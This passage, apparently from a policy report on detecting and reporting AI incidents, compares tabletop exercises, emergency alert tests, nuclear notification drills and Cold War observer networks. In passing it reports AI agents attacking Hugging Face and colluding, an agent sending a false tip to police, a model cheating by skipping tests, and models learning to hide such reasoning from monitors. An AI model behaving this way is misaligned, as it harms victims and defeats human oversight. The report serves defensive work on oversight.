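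On authority, players in all four games wanted to shut down dangerous systems but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to disconnect them selectively, and they would have needed the manufacturers' cooperation. They wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had not done the thinking needed to produce one.

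Players in one game pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised much of the telecommunications system, so officials could not trust their usual means of communication. An incident office that can be reached only by email has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Players in all four games also wanted a private channel to China, set up in advance. In the two games that discussed messages to the public, players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy suspect machines. Some thought the threat might justify it, and others feared losing equipment needed for the recovery.

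Smith and colleagues publish a breakdown of the players, which adds up to 50 places in the four games. Current or former government officials filled 17, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. In the third game, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. RAND reasonably wanted a wide range of people, because nobody is an expert on an event that has never happened. But when several groups ask for the same capability, the agreement may partly reflect what AI policy analysts already believed.

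A later volume in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, on its Societal Warfare games (2026), covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, again acted as the Principals Committee. In this scenario, China runs an influence campaign in the United States that exploits anger about AI safety and jobs lost to AI, then moves on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

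The players had trouble telling protest, foreign influence, computer intrusion and sabotage apart, and struggled to determine who was behind the campaign in time for it to be useful. They also noted that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, and have to respond without clear communication with federal agencies or an understanding of the systems under attack. RAND recommends making clear who leads when a campaign crosses jurisdictions, and developing ways for the United States and its allies to identify an attacker jointly.

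The gap between federal and state officials is plausible, and Philadelphia's police later became the first to receive an AI agent's false tip. But RAND mentions no serving state or local officials in its description of the players, so people with mostly federal or academic experience were probably imagining both sides of the conversation. RAND also reports that the players found hostile stories to succeed because their audiences already distrusted the government and AI firms. This finding is weaker still, because no audience took part in the games, so it was an assumption in the scenario or an opinion about it.

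### The European exercises

RAND Europe used the same method with serving governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as members of a national cabinet.

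In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly supported and funded FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, an equally capable rival model appears that has few safeguards and is free for anyone to download and run. The cabinet could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but it has no such influence over copies of the rival model.

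The officials had no agreed point at which a series of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. RAND's earlier study of loss of control had already found that such thresholds were missing, and the games provide some evidence of the consequences. This evidence is better than most of what the games produced because it describes how the officials used their time, while much of the rest describes what players said they would need. It doesn't establish that a written threshold would have made the officials faster. RAND could test this by giving a threshold to half of the groups and comparing how long each half took to decide.

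The officials depended on FlowGPT's developer for information about its risks and had no independent way to check it. They also had no overall picture of how exposed their infrastructure and government systems were, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. International negotiations moved too slowly for the crisis. The groups discussed whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or to send warnings widely, even to potential adversaries.

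RAND published these findings on 1 July 2026, ten days before the intrusion into Hugging Face. The dependence on developers proved realistic, since OpenAI is still the main source of information about the warnings it missed.

FlowGPT's public funding also made it harder to act against the developer, because the government would have had to admit that it had backed the wrong company and accept the economic cost. Officials in that position have a reason to play down a report. A ministry that promotes a national AI company may therefore be a poor choice to receive reports about it, even if its staff are competent.

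### The developers' own exercises

AI companies also rehearse emergencies in private. In October 2026 Axios reported that leading developers were working through scenarios for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. The event they have in mind is most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water. It might begin with agents escaping from a test or with someone misusing a commercially available model. OpenAI said that in its preparedness exercises "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it doesn't consider them inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

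Much of this planning concerns the political consequences. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*, which also relays the Axios story, describes preparations to brief Congress before angry legislators write new laws. This preparation is understandable, but it starts after the incident is widely known, so a company could perform well in such an exercise and still leave an alert unread for two months.

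OpenAI's exercises may cover earlier stages as well. Its statement doesn't say whether the scenarios include telling a victim or a government office, or whether anyone outside the company takes part. Developers may also run technical drills that they don't publicise. Without published results, outsiders can't learn from these drills or give developers credit for them.

### From missing plans to missed reports

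Discussion is a good way to find out that nobody is in charge. If the officials who would have to use a plan have never heard of one, then either no plan exists or nobody has told them about it, and either problem is worth fixing. The European officials' missing thresholds and the American players' missing shutdown plan are findings of this kind. An organiser can get such findings in an afternoon without alarming anyone.

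Other faults appear only when people don't know they are looking at an incident. The table compares some of the 2026 failures with what a tabletop exercise could have exposed beforehand.

| What went wrong in 2026 | Could a tabletop have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it or which developer to tell | Largely. A facilitator could have asked whom a victim should call when the source is unknown |
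| OpenAI's leaders did not know about the agents' message board | Partly. Staff could have discussed who tells the leaders, but not shown that they would do it |
| OpenAI took 10 to 40 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal | Partly. A discussion could have exposed a missing contact, but not a reluctance to report |
| OpenAI's on-call staff thought that they had an explanation for the alert of 27 June | No. In a tabletop the facilitator tells participants that something serious has happened |
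| Evidence of three break-ins stayed in Anthropic's records for up to three months | Hardly. Staff could have described how they review records, but not how often they miss something |
| The Philadelphia police's filter marked an AI agent's tip as spam | No. No message passes through a real filter |

The scale of the scenarios makes this limit more severe. RAND's players begin with 26 deaths or a wave of attacks on their country, and the companies reportedly imagine a city without power or water. Nobody needs training to notice such events. The incidents of 2026 first appeared as an alert that staff thought they could explain, an incomplete visa form and a tip in a spam folder. An exercise on a small, ambiguous event like these would be less exciting for a cabinet, but it would come closer to the point at which the real network failed. Lucas made a related point about CISA's exercise, arguing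 that security discussions focus on prevention when detecting intrusions sooner brings greater gains.

The exercises have also left most of the repairs without an owner. Smith and colleagues call their publication an after-action report, but it doesn't meet emergency planners' stricter definition of the term. It lists seven capabilities and five playbooks that the players wanted, without naming an official to produce each one or setting a date. RAND isn't at fault for this, because a research institute can't give orders to a government department. CISA could have assigned repairs internally, and it did produce one, the playbook. But its page about the exercises links only to the first scenario and not to a list of faults, so outsiders can't check whether anyone repaired them.

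No published account of these exercises describes anyone using a live reporting channel, for example by sending a test report to the address a real one would go to and timing how long a duty officer took to open it. CISA came closest in its second exercise, in which participants used a draft of the actual procedure, but only in discussion. A company or an intelligence agency may have held a live exercise in secret. The UK AI Security Institute's test runs in July 2026 accidentally reached real people, but the institute was studying how agents behave, not whether anyone would report them.

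CISA has experience with a more demanding kind of test, the staged break-ins that Bennet described. The AI equivalent would be a planted incident, which testers could put in front of a developer's monitors or send to a public office's mailbox.

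## Two warning networks that are tested regularly: US emergency alerts and nuclear accident notification

Some other fields routinely test their live warning channels. American radio and television stations must be able to relay a message from the president to the whole country, and since 2011 the government has sent test messages through the real system. Governments have promised to warn one another of nuclear accidents, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that it can reach the officials who would handle such a warning. Both networks are meant for events so rare that ordinary use would not reveal their faults.

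### How a national alert travels

The Emergency Alert System (EAS) is meant for a catastrophe in which electricity and most communications may fail. It therefore depends on broadcast radio, which people can receive on a battery-powered set. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates the stations that take part, and the FCC's *Strengthening the Emergency Alert System (EAS)* (2013) describes the route:

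1. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, sends a special code over a secure telephone line to a group of "primary entry point" stations. There were 63 of them in 2011, mostly radio stations with their own power supply.
2. These stations open a live audio line to FEMA and broadcast the code and the message.
3. Local primary stations, which monitor the entry-point stations, pick up the code and rebroadcast everything.
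4. The remaining radio and television stations and cable systems pick it up from the local primaries and deliver it to the public.

The whole relay takes about 40 seconds. Equipment at each station reads the code for the type of emergency and the area, and passes the message on if the code matches its settings. Since June 2012, stations have also been required to have equipment that can receive alerts over the internet from FEMA's Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which can supply clearer sound and versions in other languages.

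Until 2011 nobody had tested this route from end to end. Stations ran weekly and monthly tests, FEMA checked its lines to the entry-point stations, the National Weather Service tested its transmitters, and states tested their emergency centres. No president had ever sent the live message that every station must carry. Stations did relay thousands of real alerts a year about storms and missing children, but those alerts use recorded messages that a station may decline to broadcast, so their success was little evidence that a live, mandatory message would get through.

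### The first national test

FEMA and the FCC spent about two years preparing for the test and held two trials in Alaska. At 2 p.m. Eastern time on 9 November 2011, FEMA sent a 30-second message using the code reserved for a real presidential alert. A test code existed, but the rules did not let it work the same way, so using it would not have shown whether a real alert would work.

Stations and cable systems filed 16,731 reports and recorded receiving the message in 82 per cent of them. The figure was 95 per cent for entry-point stations, 82 per cent for local primaries, 84 per cent for ordinary broadcasters at the end of the relay and 73 per cent for cable systems. Losses did not build up from link to link as they did in the earlier six-link example. One likely reason is that stations could monitor more than one source, so one silent station did not cut off everyone below it.

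The most widespread fault was a malfunction near the top of the network, at the entry-point level, that added a second set of alert tones to the message. The extra tones garbled the sound for many stations further down and caused some equipment to cut the message off. Three entry-point stations received the message but failed to broadcast it.

Most stations in Oregon could not broadcast a complete message. Portland had no entry-point station, so under the state's plan, stations in western Oregon were to monitor a public radio station that would get the message by satellite. That station received poor sound, and its equipment rejected the message's location code. The message used the code for Washington, D.C., because the system had no code for the whole country.

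Manufacturers had also read the FCC's rules differently. The message carried a transmission time of 2:03, although FEMA sent it at 2:00. Equipment made by Monroe Electronics waited until the stated time, while other makers' equipment ignored it and relayed the message at once. One participant's equipment could not rebroadcast a national alert shorter than 75 seconds, so it could not relay the 30-second message.

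A tabletop exercise might have exposed Portland's missing entry-point station, since anyone could have found that gap on a map. It probably would not have exposed the difference in how stations handled the clock, because engineers at both kinds of station would have said their equipment complied with the rules, and both could have defended that answer.

The 82 per cent figure is uncertain because many stations never filed the compulsory report. Reports were due by 27 December 2011 but were still arriving in November 2012. If stations whose equipment had failed were less likely to file, the true figure was lower. Texas broadcasters told the FCC informally that only 22 of their 1,252 participating stations had missed the message, so the network worked much better in some places than in others.

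### Whether the repairs worked

FEMA ran further national tests in 2016, 2017, 2018, 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2026. The table gives results for five of the tests. The 2016 figures come from the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Releases Its Initial Findings* (2016). The 2019 and 2021 figures come from Communications Daily's *2021 US EAS Test an Improvement but Has PEP Issues* (2022). The 2023 figures come from the Michigan Association of Broadcasters' *FCC Releases October 2023 National EAS Test Report* (2024), which reproduces the FCC's summary.

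| Test | Route | Received the message | Retransmitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | Broadcast relay only | 82% | – |
| September 2016 | Relay and internet | 94% | 85% |
| August 2019 | Broadcast relay only | 82.5% | 79.8% |
| August 2021 | Broadcast relay only | 89.3% | 87.1% |
| October 2023 | Relay and internet | 96.6% | 93.6% |

Much of the improvement in the 2016 test seems to have come from letting stations receive the message over the internet as well as through the broadcast relay. The FCC attributed the significant improvement to the lessons of 2011 and a new electronic reporting system. But when FEMA ran the 2019 test through the relay alone, 82.5 per cent of participants received the message, almost the same share as in 2011. The comparison is not exact, because the participants and the code had changed, but it suggests that the relay itself was little better than before.

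This matters because the relay exists for disasters in which the internet may not work. In 2021, FEMA used only the relay to find out whether the system could deliver messages without the internet, according to the Michigan Association of Broadcasters' *FCC* (2022). The relay improved between 2019 and 2021, as the number of entry-point stations reporting problems fell from 12 to 7. But in 2021 one station still sent out the alert without sound, and 32 of the 41 participants that monitored it reported passing on the silent alert, according to Radio World.

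Participation meanwhile fell from 78.6 per cent in 2019 to 75.3 per cent in 2021, which makes the improvement harder to judge. The share of the whole network that received the message in 2021 could be anywhere from about 67 per cent (0.753 × 0.893), if none of the missing participants received it, to about 92 per cent, if all of them did. The true share is presumably well inside that range, but the range is wide enough that the seven-point rise among those who reported could easily not hold for the whole network.

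In the 2023 test, about 23 per cent of the equipment in use ran outdated software or no longer received regular updates. Fully updated equipment received the message 97 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for equipment whose maker no longer supported its software. Some local results were far below the national average. Only 20 per cent of participants in the Northern Mariana Islands and 33.3 per cent in Guam retransmitted the message. Old equipment may explain some of the failures in US territories, according to Radio World's *FCC Hopes to Fortify EAS in U.S. Territories*, though stations on the mainland have the same problem.

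The latest test took place on 17 November 2026. An official told CNN that it went smoothly (*'This is only a test'*, 2026), and *Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Major Hiccups* (Langan, 2026) relayed early reports of no major technical problems. Such statements are weak evidence, since the FCC also called the 2011 test a success even though nearly a fifth of the reports recorded no message. The stations' detailed reports, due by 4 January 2027 (Legal 500, *Reminder*, 2026), will provide better evidence.

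Even those reports will describe how stations performed with advance notice. The FCC announced the date and exact time of the 2026 test two months ahead, according to the Massachusetts Broadcasters Association's *FCC announces nationwide EAS test Nov. 17* (2026). An engineer who checked an alert box the week of the test for the first time in a year would have improved the station's result without improving its usual readiness. The FCC and FEMA have good reason to give notice, though, since listeners could mistake a test alert for a real one.

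### Who is responsible for which part

FEMA develops, operates and maintains the national part of the system. The FCC writes the rules for stations, collects their test results and can penalise those that do not comply. The National Weather Service sends most of its warnings through the same stations. Volunteer committees in each state, usually made up of broadcasters and emergency officials, write the plans that tell every station which sources to monitor. A 1981 memorandum, a 1995 presidential statement and a 2006 executive order divide the federal duties. In the terms used earlier, FEMA is the operator, but no single body clearly owns the whole chain.

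One result was that national testing started late. Each body tested its own part for decades, and a national test happened only after the FCC raised the matter in a 2009 review and the Executive Office of the President joined the three agencies in a working group. In its 2013 report, the FCC credited that office's oversight with ensuring accountability and recommended reconvening the group. The agencies evidently found it useful to have a higher office that could ask each of them what it had done.

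Repairs were quicker when one agency could make them alone. By April 2013 FEMA had corrected the configuration that produced the duplicate tones, repaired or replaced equipment at the three failed entry-point stations, and added coverage in Portland. FEMA also recommended a national location code, but this was harder to put in place because only the FCC could change the rules, which bound thousands of stations and the companies that made their equipment. The FCC asked for comments twice before changing the rules on codes nearly four years after the test, according to CommLawBlog's *From 2011 nationwide test, lessons learned lead to system tweaks* (2015). The next national test was in September 2016, almost five years after the first.

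The division of duties does not fully explain this delay. A single agency would also have had to consult stations before requiring them to change their equipment. FEMA was slow even with its own project, IPAWS, which it began in 2004. Five years later, the congressional auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported limited progress, according to GAO's *Emergency Alerting* (2013).

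The state plans show more clearly what happens when nobody has full responsibility for a link. In 2011, several stations could not tell from their plans whom they were supposed to monitor, and the plans differed so much that the FCC and FEMA struggled to map how an alert would spread across the country. Stations still had trouble finding and following some plans in 2016. According to Radio World, the number of participants that apparently did not know their role in the relay had risen in 2021. The federal agencies could see this problem in their test results for ten years, but the plans that partly caused it belonged to volunteers.

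The FCC and FEMA still oversee separate parts of the alert system. In June 2026 the FCC adopted security rules to protect stations' alert equipment from hijacking, but its *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026) leaves out IPAWS because it falls under FEMA. An alert can therefore pass through two sets of safeguards that no single proceeding has examined together.

One advantage of this arrangement is that the FCC can publish poor results without evaluating its own work, since it does not operate the national system. But it is only partly independent, because it relied on FEMA's own explanation of the 2011 malfunction at the top of the relay.

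### Nuclear accidents: a duty to notify, and someone to answer

Two days after the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, staff at a Swedish nuclear plant detected its fallout. The Soviet Union acknowledged the accident that evening. In September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which applies to accidents that may spread radiation across a border at a level that matters for another country's safety. The country where the accident happens must promptly tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the IAEA, the countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. Each member country names a contact point that must be available at all hours. A companion treaty covers requests for help.

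The convention thus addresses the delay in notification. It relies on somebody in the country concerned already knowing of the accident, which is fairly likely after a reactor explosion.

The IAEA tests these arrangements through "Convention Exercises", or ConvEx, at three levels. ConvEx-1 tests the communication links with contact points and how quickly they respond. The official body concerned and the IAEA's emergency centre must make contact within a set time, and they also confirm the registered contact details. ConvEx-2 tests particular procedures, such as exchanging information or arranging assistance. ConvEx-3 is a full-scale exercise that simulates a severe emergency, with staff working around the clock.

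Even mid-level exercises can be large. In a ConvEx-2b exercise in March 2021, 18 countries acted as states requesting help, while 29 countries and five international organisations acted as helpers. In a ConvEx-2c exercise, 30 responders at the IAEA's centre stayed in continuous contact with 30 countries that had activated their own emergency centres.

The IAEA holds a ConvEx-3 exercise every three to five years. The June 2017 exercise simulated an accident at a nuclear power plant and involved 82 states and 11 international organisations, according to PreventionWeb's *IAEA and Hungary to conduct international exercise to test global response*. The June 2025 exercise lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries and ten international organisations, according to the WHO (2025). Specialist teams from seven countries also measured radiation from the air and on the ground, according to JOIFF's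 *International Nuclear Emergency Drill Evaluates Global Response to Simulated Reactor Crisis*. A 36-hour exercise includes at least one night and several shift changes, when messages are most likely to be delayed because the recipient has gone home.

The order of the levels makes sense because a ConvEx-1 call can reveal in minutes that a country's registered number no longer works, without occupying 75 governments for a day and a half. The larger exercises can then concentrate on faults that appear only when many countries act at once, such as two governments giving the public different advice.

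The IAEA publishes much less about results than the FCC does. Its overview of the exercises gives neither the share of contact points that answered nor their response times, and the announcements of the large exercises give attendance figures, which don't measure performance. Fewer than half of the IAEA's member states took part in 2017 or 2025, and those with the weakest arrangements may well be the ones that stayed away. The agency does collect findings and planned a technical meeting on the lessons of the 2025 exercise. Governments that attend such meetings may learn a good deal about the faults, but nobody else can check whether the same faults recur unless the findings are published.

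### What an AI incident network could copy

Test calls to contact points would be the easiest practice to adopt. An office that receives AI incident reports could call each large developer at an unannounced hour, record how long it takes someone to answer, and ask whether that person can reach someone with authority to stop a model. Developers could test the office in the same way. The US–China channel for AI incidents could start with such calls, which don't require either side to reveal anything about its models.

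A test should check whether the recipient can pass a report to the right person, as well as whether the report arrives. In 2011 some stations received the alert but could not pass it on, and in 2016 the share of stations that received the alert was nine percentage points higher than the share that retransmitted it. An AI incident report would fail in the same way if the duty officer who opened it didn't know which analyst should have it. In the billing case, a test that only checked delivery to the mailbox would have missed everything that happened after 9 a.m. on Monday.

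The test was repeated under similar conditions, so the FCC's figures could show that the relay had hardly improved by 2019. An AI incident office that adds an online reporting form should therefore sometimes test its telephone line with the form switched off. Otherwise its results may improve for years while nobody answers the line, and it would discover this during an attack on its computers.

Results are harder to publish anonymously when only a few companies take part. The FCC keeps each station's report confidential and publishes totals, which protects a single station among 16,731. But in 2011 it withheld separate figures for satellite television companies because only two had taken part, and a total would have revealed both companies' results. If four or five AI developers took part in a test, a published failure rate of 20 or 25 per cent would show that one had failed, and people would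 try to guess which. The organisers would have to name the companies, combine several years of results, or publish the faults without the rates. Naming the companies would give the public the most information, but developers might then refuse to take part if the test were voluntary. American stations cannot refuse, because FCC rules require them to take part in the test and report on it.

### Where the comparison fails

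Both networks carry warnings that the receiver can recognise. A national alert begins with a machine-readable code, so equipment can recognise it without assessing how serious the event is. Instruments can measure radiation far from its source, as Sweden's did in 1986 without help from the Soviet Union. Experts may disagree about how dangerous a reading is, but they can agree that it is above normal.

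An AI incident has no such signature. The Philadelphia police and the State Department could both have scored perfectly on a monthly contact check and still have seen nothing to report, because the false tip looked like spam and the visa forms looked merely incomplete.

A ConvEx-1 call or a national alert test also begins after someone has decided to send a message, so it can measure whether the message is received, and sometimes what follows, but not whether anyone notices an incident or recognizes it as one. Contact checks might have shortened the time Anthropic took to tell the police about the false tip, but not the much longer time it took to discover the tip. An office could therefore do well in the kind of test that is easiest to copy and still miss most incidents.

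The source of an AI incident may also be unknown, whereas a nuclear power plant has a known location and a government responsible for it. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it, so even with a perfect list of contacts, it would have had to call several companies.

The participants in both older networks are also known in advance, because the FCC has a register of stations and the IAEA has a register of contact points. Those who came across AI agents in 2026 included a volunteer software maintainer, a police department and an office that processes visa forms, and nobody would have thought to register them beforehand.

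## Civilian and official observers

In the 1950s the US Air Force tried to recruit its observers in advance. The Ground Observer Corps, a network of civilian volunteers, watched from July 1950 to January 1959 for Soviet bombers that might fly in too low for radar. More than 800,000 people served in it, many of them teenagers and housewives, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ground Observer Corps* (2006). The Air Force tested the volunteers with planted incidents on a very large scale, flying aircraft over their posts and counting the reports. *The History of the Ground Observer Corps* (Volan, 1968), an official Air Force history, records the results.

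### How a sighting travelled

A volunteer who saw or heard an aircraft telephoned a regional filter centre and began with the words "aircraft flash". In an example from *Operation Skywatch* (Phillips, 2021), the caller gives the post's code name, the type of aircraft, its height, any delay since the sighting, and the direction of flight. At the filter centre, volunteers and a few Air Force staff plotted the reports on a large map. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they could usually match an aircraft to a civilian flight plan. If they couldn't, they might alert an Air Force control centre, which could send fighters to look.

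British observers in the Second World War had direct telephone lines and got a report to the fighter command in under 40 seconds on average. In several of the American corps's nationwide drills, a report took more than 10 minutes just to reach the filter centre, long enough for a bomber flying at 300 miles an hour to cover 50 miles.

Responsibility for the corps was split between the states, which were supposed to recruit the volunteers, and the Air Force, which trained them and used their reports. In 1952 Pennsylvania's civil defence director told the Air Force to claim ownership of the corps and not "look at it as an orphan child". A few months later the state of Washington refused to keep recruiting because its attorney general had ruled that it could not spend state money on a federal function, and Oregon followed. By the end of 1954 the Air Force had mostly given up asking the states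 and was doing the work itself. It was slow to pay even the bills it had agreed to cover. One Californian post's telephone bills, of $6 for installation and $7 a month, passed through 13 endorsements in six months without anyone paying them.

### What the test flights found

The early exercises exposed simple mistakes. In September 1950, volunteers around Oakland and Pasadena often forgot to identify their post or stopped before finishing the message. In the eastern states that November, many posts were empty, and some calls took so long to get through that the plots were worthless by the time they appeared on the map.

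In July 1952 the Air Force put part of the corps on round-the-clock duty, under the name Operation Skywatch. It then flew a B-29 bomber from the East Coast to the West Coast and back at about 1,000 feet, and half of the posts along the route reported it. Posts with that reporting rate could still give a fairly reliable first warning, but they were much less useful for tracking. If each post reports an aircraft with probability 0.5, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* posts does so is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is 75 per cent for two posts and 94 per cent for four. Those figures are somewhat too high, since bad weather would affect neighbouring posts together. To work out an aircraft's speed and heading, however, plotters needed several reports of it, and the chance that three posts in a row all report it is only 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent.

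Later tests found much the same weakness. In a nationwide exercise in May 1954, the volunteers detected low-flying aircraft and could count engines in daylight, which radar could not do, but their tracks were too short to guide fighters. A 1956 study found that most tracks consisted of a single report. An office for AI incidents would face a similar problem. One report may be enough to justify stopping an agent, but finding out whose it is may take reports from several places, as it did after the Hugging Face intrusion.

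The 1954 exercise also gave analysts strong evidence that some posts listed as manned were empty. Even the best-covered region had only 7.1 manned posts per 1,000 square miles, against a goal of 16. At the start of that year the Skywatch rolls listed 355,000 volunteers, but the Air Force considered only 100,000 of them active. A long list of registered contacts is therefore poor evidence of readiness.

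Volunteers who saw nothing lost interest. One post had watched continuously since Skywatch began and, by the end of 1952, had not had any aircraft to report. The western command had already tried arranging special flights over quiet areas, which improved efficiency and morale. In the central region, some volunteers resigned after every exercise because nobody told them the results. An AI incident office might lose its best observers in the same way if it planted events and never told the people who reported them that the events were planted.

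Accurate reports also caused trouble. The Air Force had no system for identifying every aircraft over the crowded Northeast, yet volunteers there reported all those with more than one engine. The 1956 study found that control centres used few of the reports they received. An operator at the Sacramento filter centre began listening to flight-plan information and dropping reports of friendly aircraft before they reached the military. The Air Force extended the practice to other centres over the objection of its eastern command, which feared that a filter centre might pass a hostile aircraft as friendly. The Philadelphia police's spam filter later made roughly the same mistake with a false tip from an AI agent.

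In February 1957, of 19 Air Force regional commanders, five thought the corps necessary, seven thought it unnecessary and seven wanted it only for emergencies. Jets flew too high for volunteers to see, new radar covered more of the approaches, and a ballistic missile attack would have involved no bombers to intercept. The Air Force ended round-the-clock duty in January 1958 and closed the corps a year later. Volunteers had still been useful in a 1955 exercise, when Canadian observers gave the first warning of an "enemy" force about three hours before more sophisticated sources did.

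### Who can see an AI incident

The volunteers could recognise an aircraft, but observers of an AI incident each see a different part of it and may not realise that what they see is part of an incident.

| Observer | Can see | Is likely to miss | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' monitoring staff | Logs, alerts and the model's written reasoning | Effects on outsiders, and agents that other people run on their own machines | Plant a harmless breach in the records of a routine run |
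| Victims and outside maintainers | Damage or odd requests on their own systems | Whether an AI was responsible, and whose | With their managers' consent, send staff a harmless submission written by an agent |
| Users | What an agent did to their files or accounts | What it did elsewhere | Stage a malfunction in a practice account and count the reports |
| Employees | Internal warnings, and how managers answered them | Events outside their own team | Send a marked test report through the staff channel and see who reads it |
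| Journalists | What sources tell them | Events that no source thinks newsworthy | Have a willing journalist ask the incident office about an invented case |
| Volunteer databases | Patterns across published cases | Anything unpublished | Compare their entries with a compulsory register |
| Government testers | Models under controlled conditions | Ordinary use after release | Hide a known breach among the transcripts they review |
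| AI agents | Messages and code from other agents | Who is behind an anonymous agent | Send them a mixture of harmless and suspicious messages |

Monitoring staff have the best evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an OpenAI agent under evaluation whose written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping tests. But it cites findings that penalising a model for such reasoning can teach it to hide the behaviour. A company that trains its models this way may be weakening its own monitors, and a planted breach with incriminating reasoning would overstate how well those monitors work. Some planted breaches should therefore combine suspicious actions with innocent-looking reasoning.

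Victims have the opposite problem. Hugging Face, the first to disclose its incident, could not tell whose agents had attacked it. Users are slightly better off because they know which agent they were using. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to its user's computer and altered the system until the machine was unusable. The user would almost certainly notice that, but might report it only to the developer, as a fault.

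Employees and journalists can reveal what a company noticed and chose not to report. Google confirmed its May incident only after the press had reported it. These channels are hard to test because a false story planted in a newspaper would mislead its readers, and a fake complaint could harm a real manager. Testers can check only the later steps, such as whether a complaint gets past the manager it concerns.

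Official observers are not necessarily better than civilian ones. In 1916 the British War Office began replacing the policemen who watched for German air raids with soldiers, then brought the policemen back. Volan attributes this to policemen being more used to working alone without supervision. In 1956 about 12 per cent of the American corps's posts were on government sites, and 775 of these belonged to the Forest Service, whose staff were already in towers looking for fires.

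AI incident networks could similarly use staff at software registries, email providers and banks, who already watch for abuse and would mainly need to know where to send a suspicious case. PyPI, for example, removed a Claude model's malicious package, but Anthropic did not hear of it at the time. But these staff will keep looking for what their employers pay them to find. Forest Service towers stood empty in winter because there were no fires to look for, and registry staff will look for malicious code without checking whether an AI wrote it.

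Government testers can run a model with its safeguards removed and read everything it does. They see behaviour that users may never encounter, and may see it before the model is released. But they can also cause an incident, as the British test runs showed, and then they are reporting on their own actions, so a second team should review some of their transcripts.

### What press-based records leave out

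Volunteer databases collect what others have published. In October 2025 the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents, based on 5,300 reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the database's entries on self-driving cars with California's compulsory register to find out how well such records track events. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and their mileage every year.

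The two records barely resembled each other. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the companies reported up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised it only to 0.199, and no delay of up to six months produced a statistically significant correlation.

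Abraham and colleagues then sorted the months in each record separately into six phases, adapted from how health agencies describe epidemics and ranging from no known cases through rapid expansion to rare and controlled. The results agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, was therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or about 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, although California had at least one collision every month.

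The comparison is a little unfair to the database, which also covers other places and includes Teslas with a driver supervising. The paper also miscounts the period as 85 months when it contains 74. Even so, press coverage is not a good measure of how often self-driving cars crash. The paper's criticism is unlikely to reflect hostility to the database, since Sean McGregor, who co-wrote the paper, belongs to the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs it.

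A complete count could also mislead. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the number per million miles fell. The fall is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.274), so it may be noise. But without the mileage, nobody could have checked whether the cars were getting safer or just driving more. If reports about AI agents doubled next year, an incident office would need to know how much their use had grown to tell whether the agents had become less reliable.

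Databases also influence the press on which they depend. Early in 2026 the AI Incident Database called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model" in a blog post. Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues cite this as a reason for expert panels to make such judgements, with the data as one input. They show that a reader who knows the industry can use the database's articles to identify major changes in it, such as the arrival and withdrawal of the car company Cruise. But they had already seen the Californian figures, so a fairer test would use experts who had not.

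Even an accurate entry rarely explains why an incident happened. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases usually lack an agent's reasoning and browser history, which developers keep private. Investigators would need activity logs, system documentation, and details of the tools the system used. An office can learn from a database that three companies have had similar trouble, but it must get the evidence from the companies themselves.

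### AI agents that file reports

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents report incidents themselves. A developer can monitor its own agent but may not see the effect of malicious code or instructions that its agent passes to someone else's agent, whereas the receiving agent can. Agents could also report on other agents that people run on their own computers, where no company is monitoring them. The proposal calls for tools that let agents collect evidence and file reports, and ways to filter out worthless reports and analyse the rest in bulk.

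Filtering is probably the hardest part. Suppose, for illustration, that agents send an office 10,000 reports a month, of which 20 are genuine, and that a filter keeps 95 per cent of the genuine reports and only 1 per cent of the others. Staff would then read 19 genuine reports and about 100 false ones, so about five in six would still be false. The same problem arises whenever genuine cases are rare. Chan and colleagues also warn that attackers could flood an office with convincing reports to distract it from a real incident. They suggest tying each agent to a person or company accountable for it, which would discourage abuse but exclude some anonymous witnesses.

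The false murder tip in Philadelphia was a report from an AI agent to a public office. The police's filter correctly rejected it as evidence about the murder but should not have treated it as ordinary spam. An incident office should keep a sample of what its filter rejects for a person to read. It should also be wary of relying on agents to report copies of themselves, since OpenAI's agents collaborated in the attack on Hugging Face. Testers could show an agent the same harmless breach, committed in some trials by a copy of itself and in others by another company's model, and compare how often it reports each.

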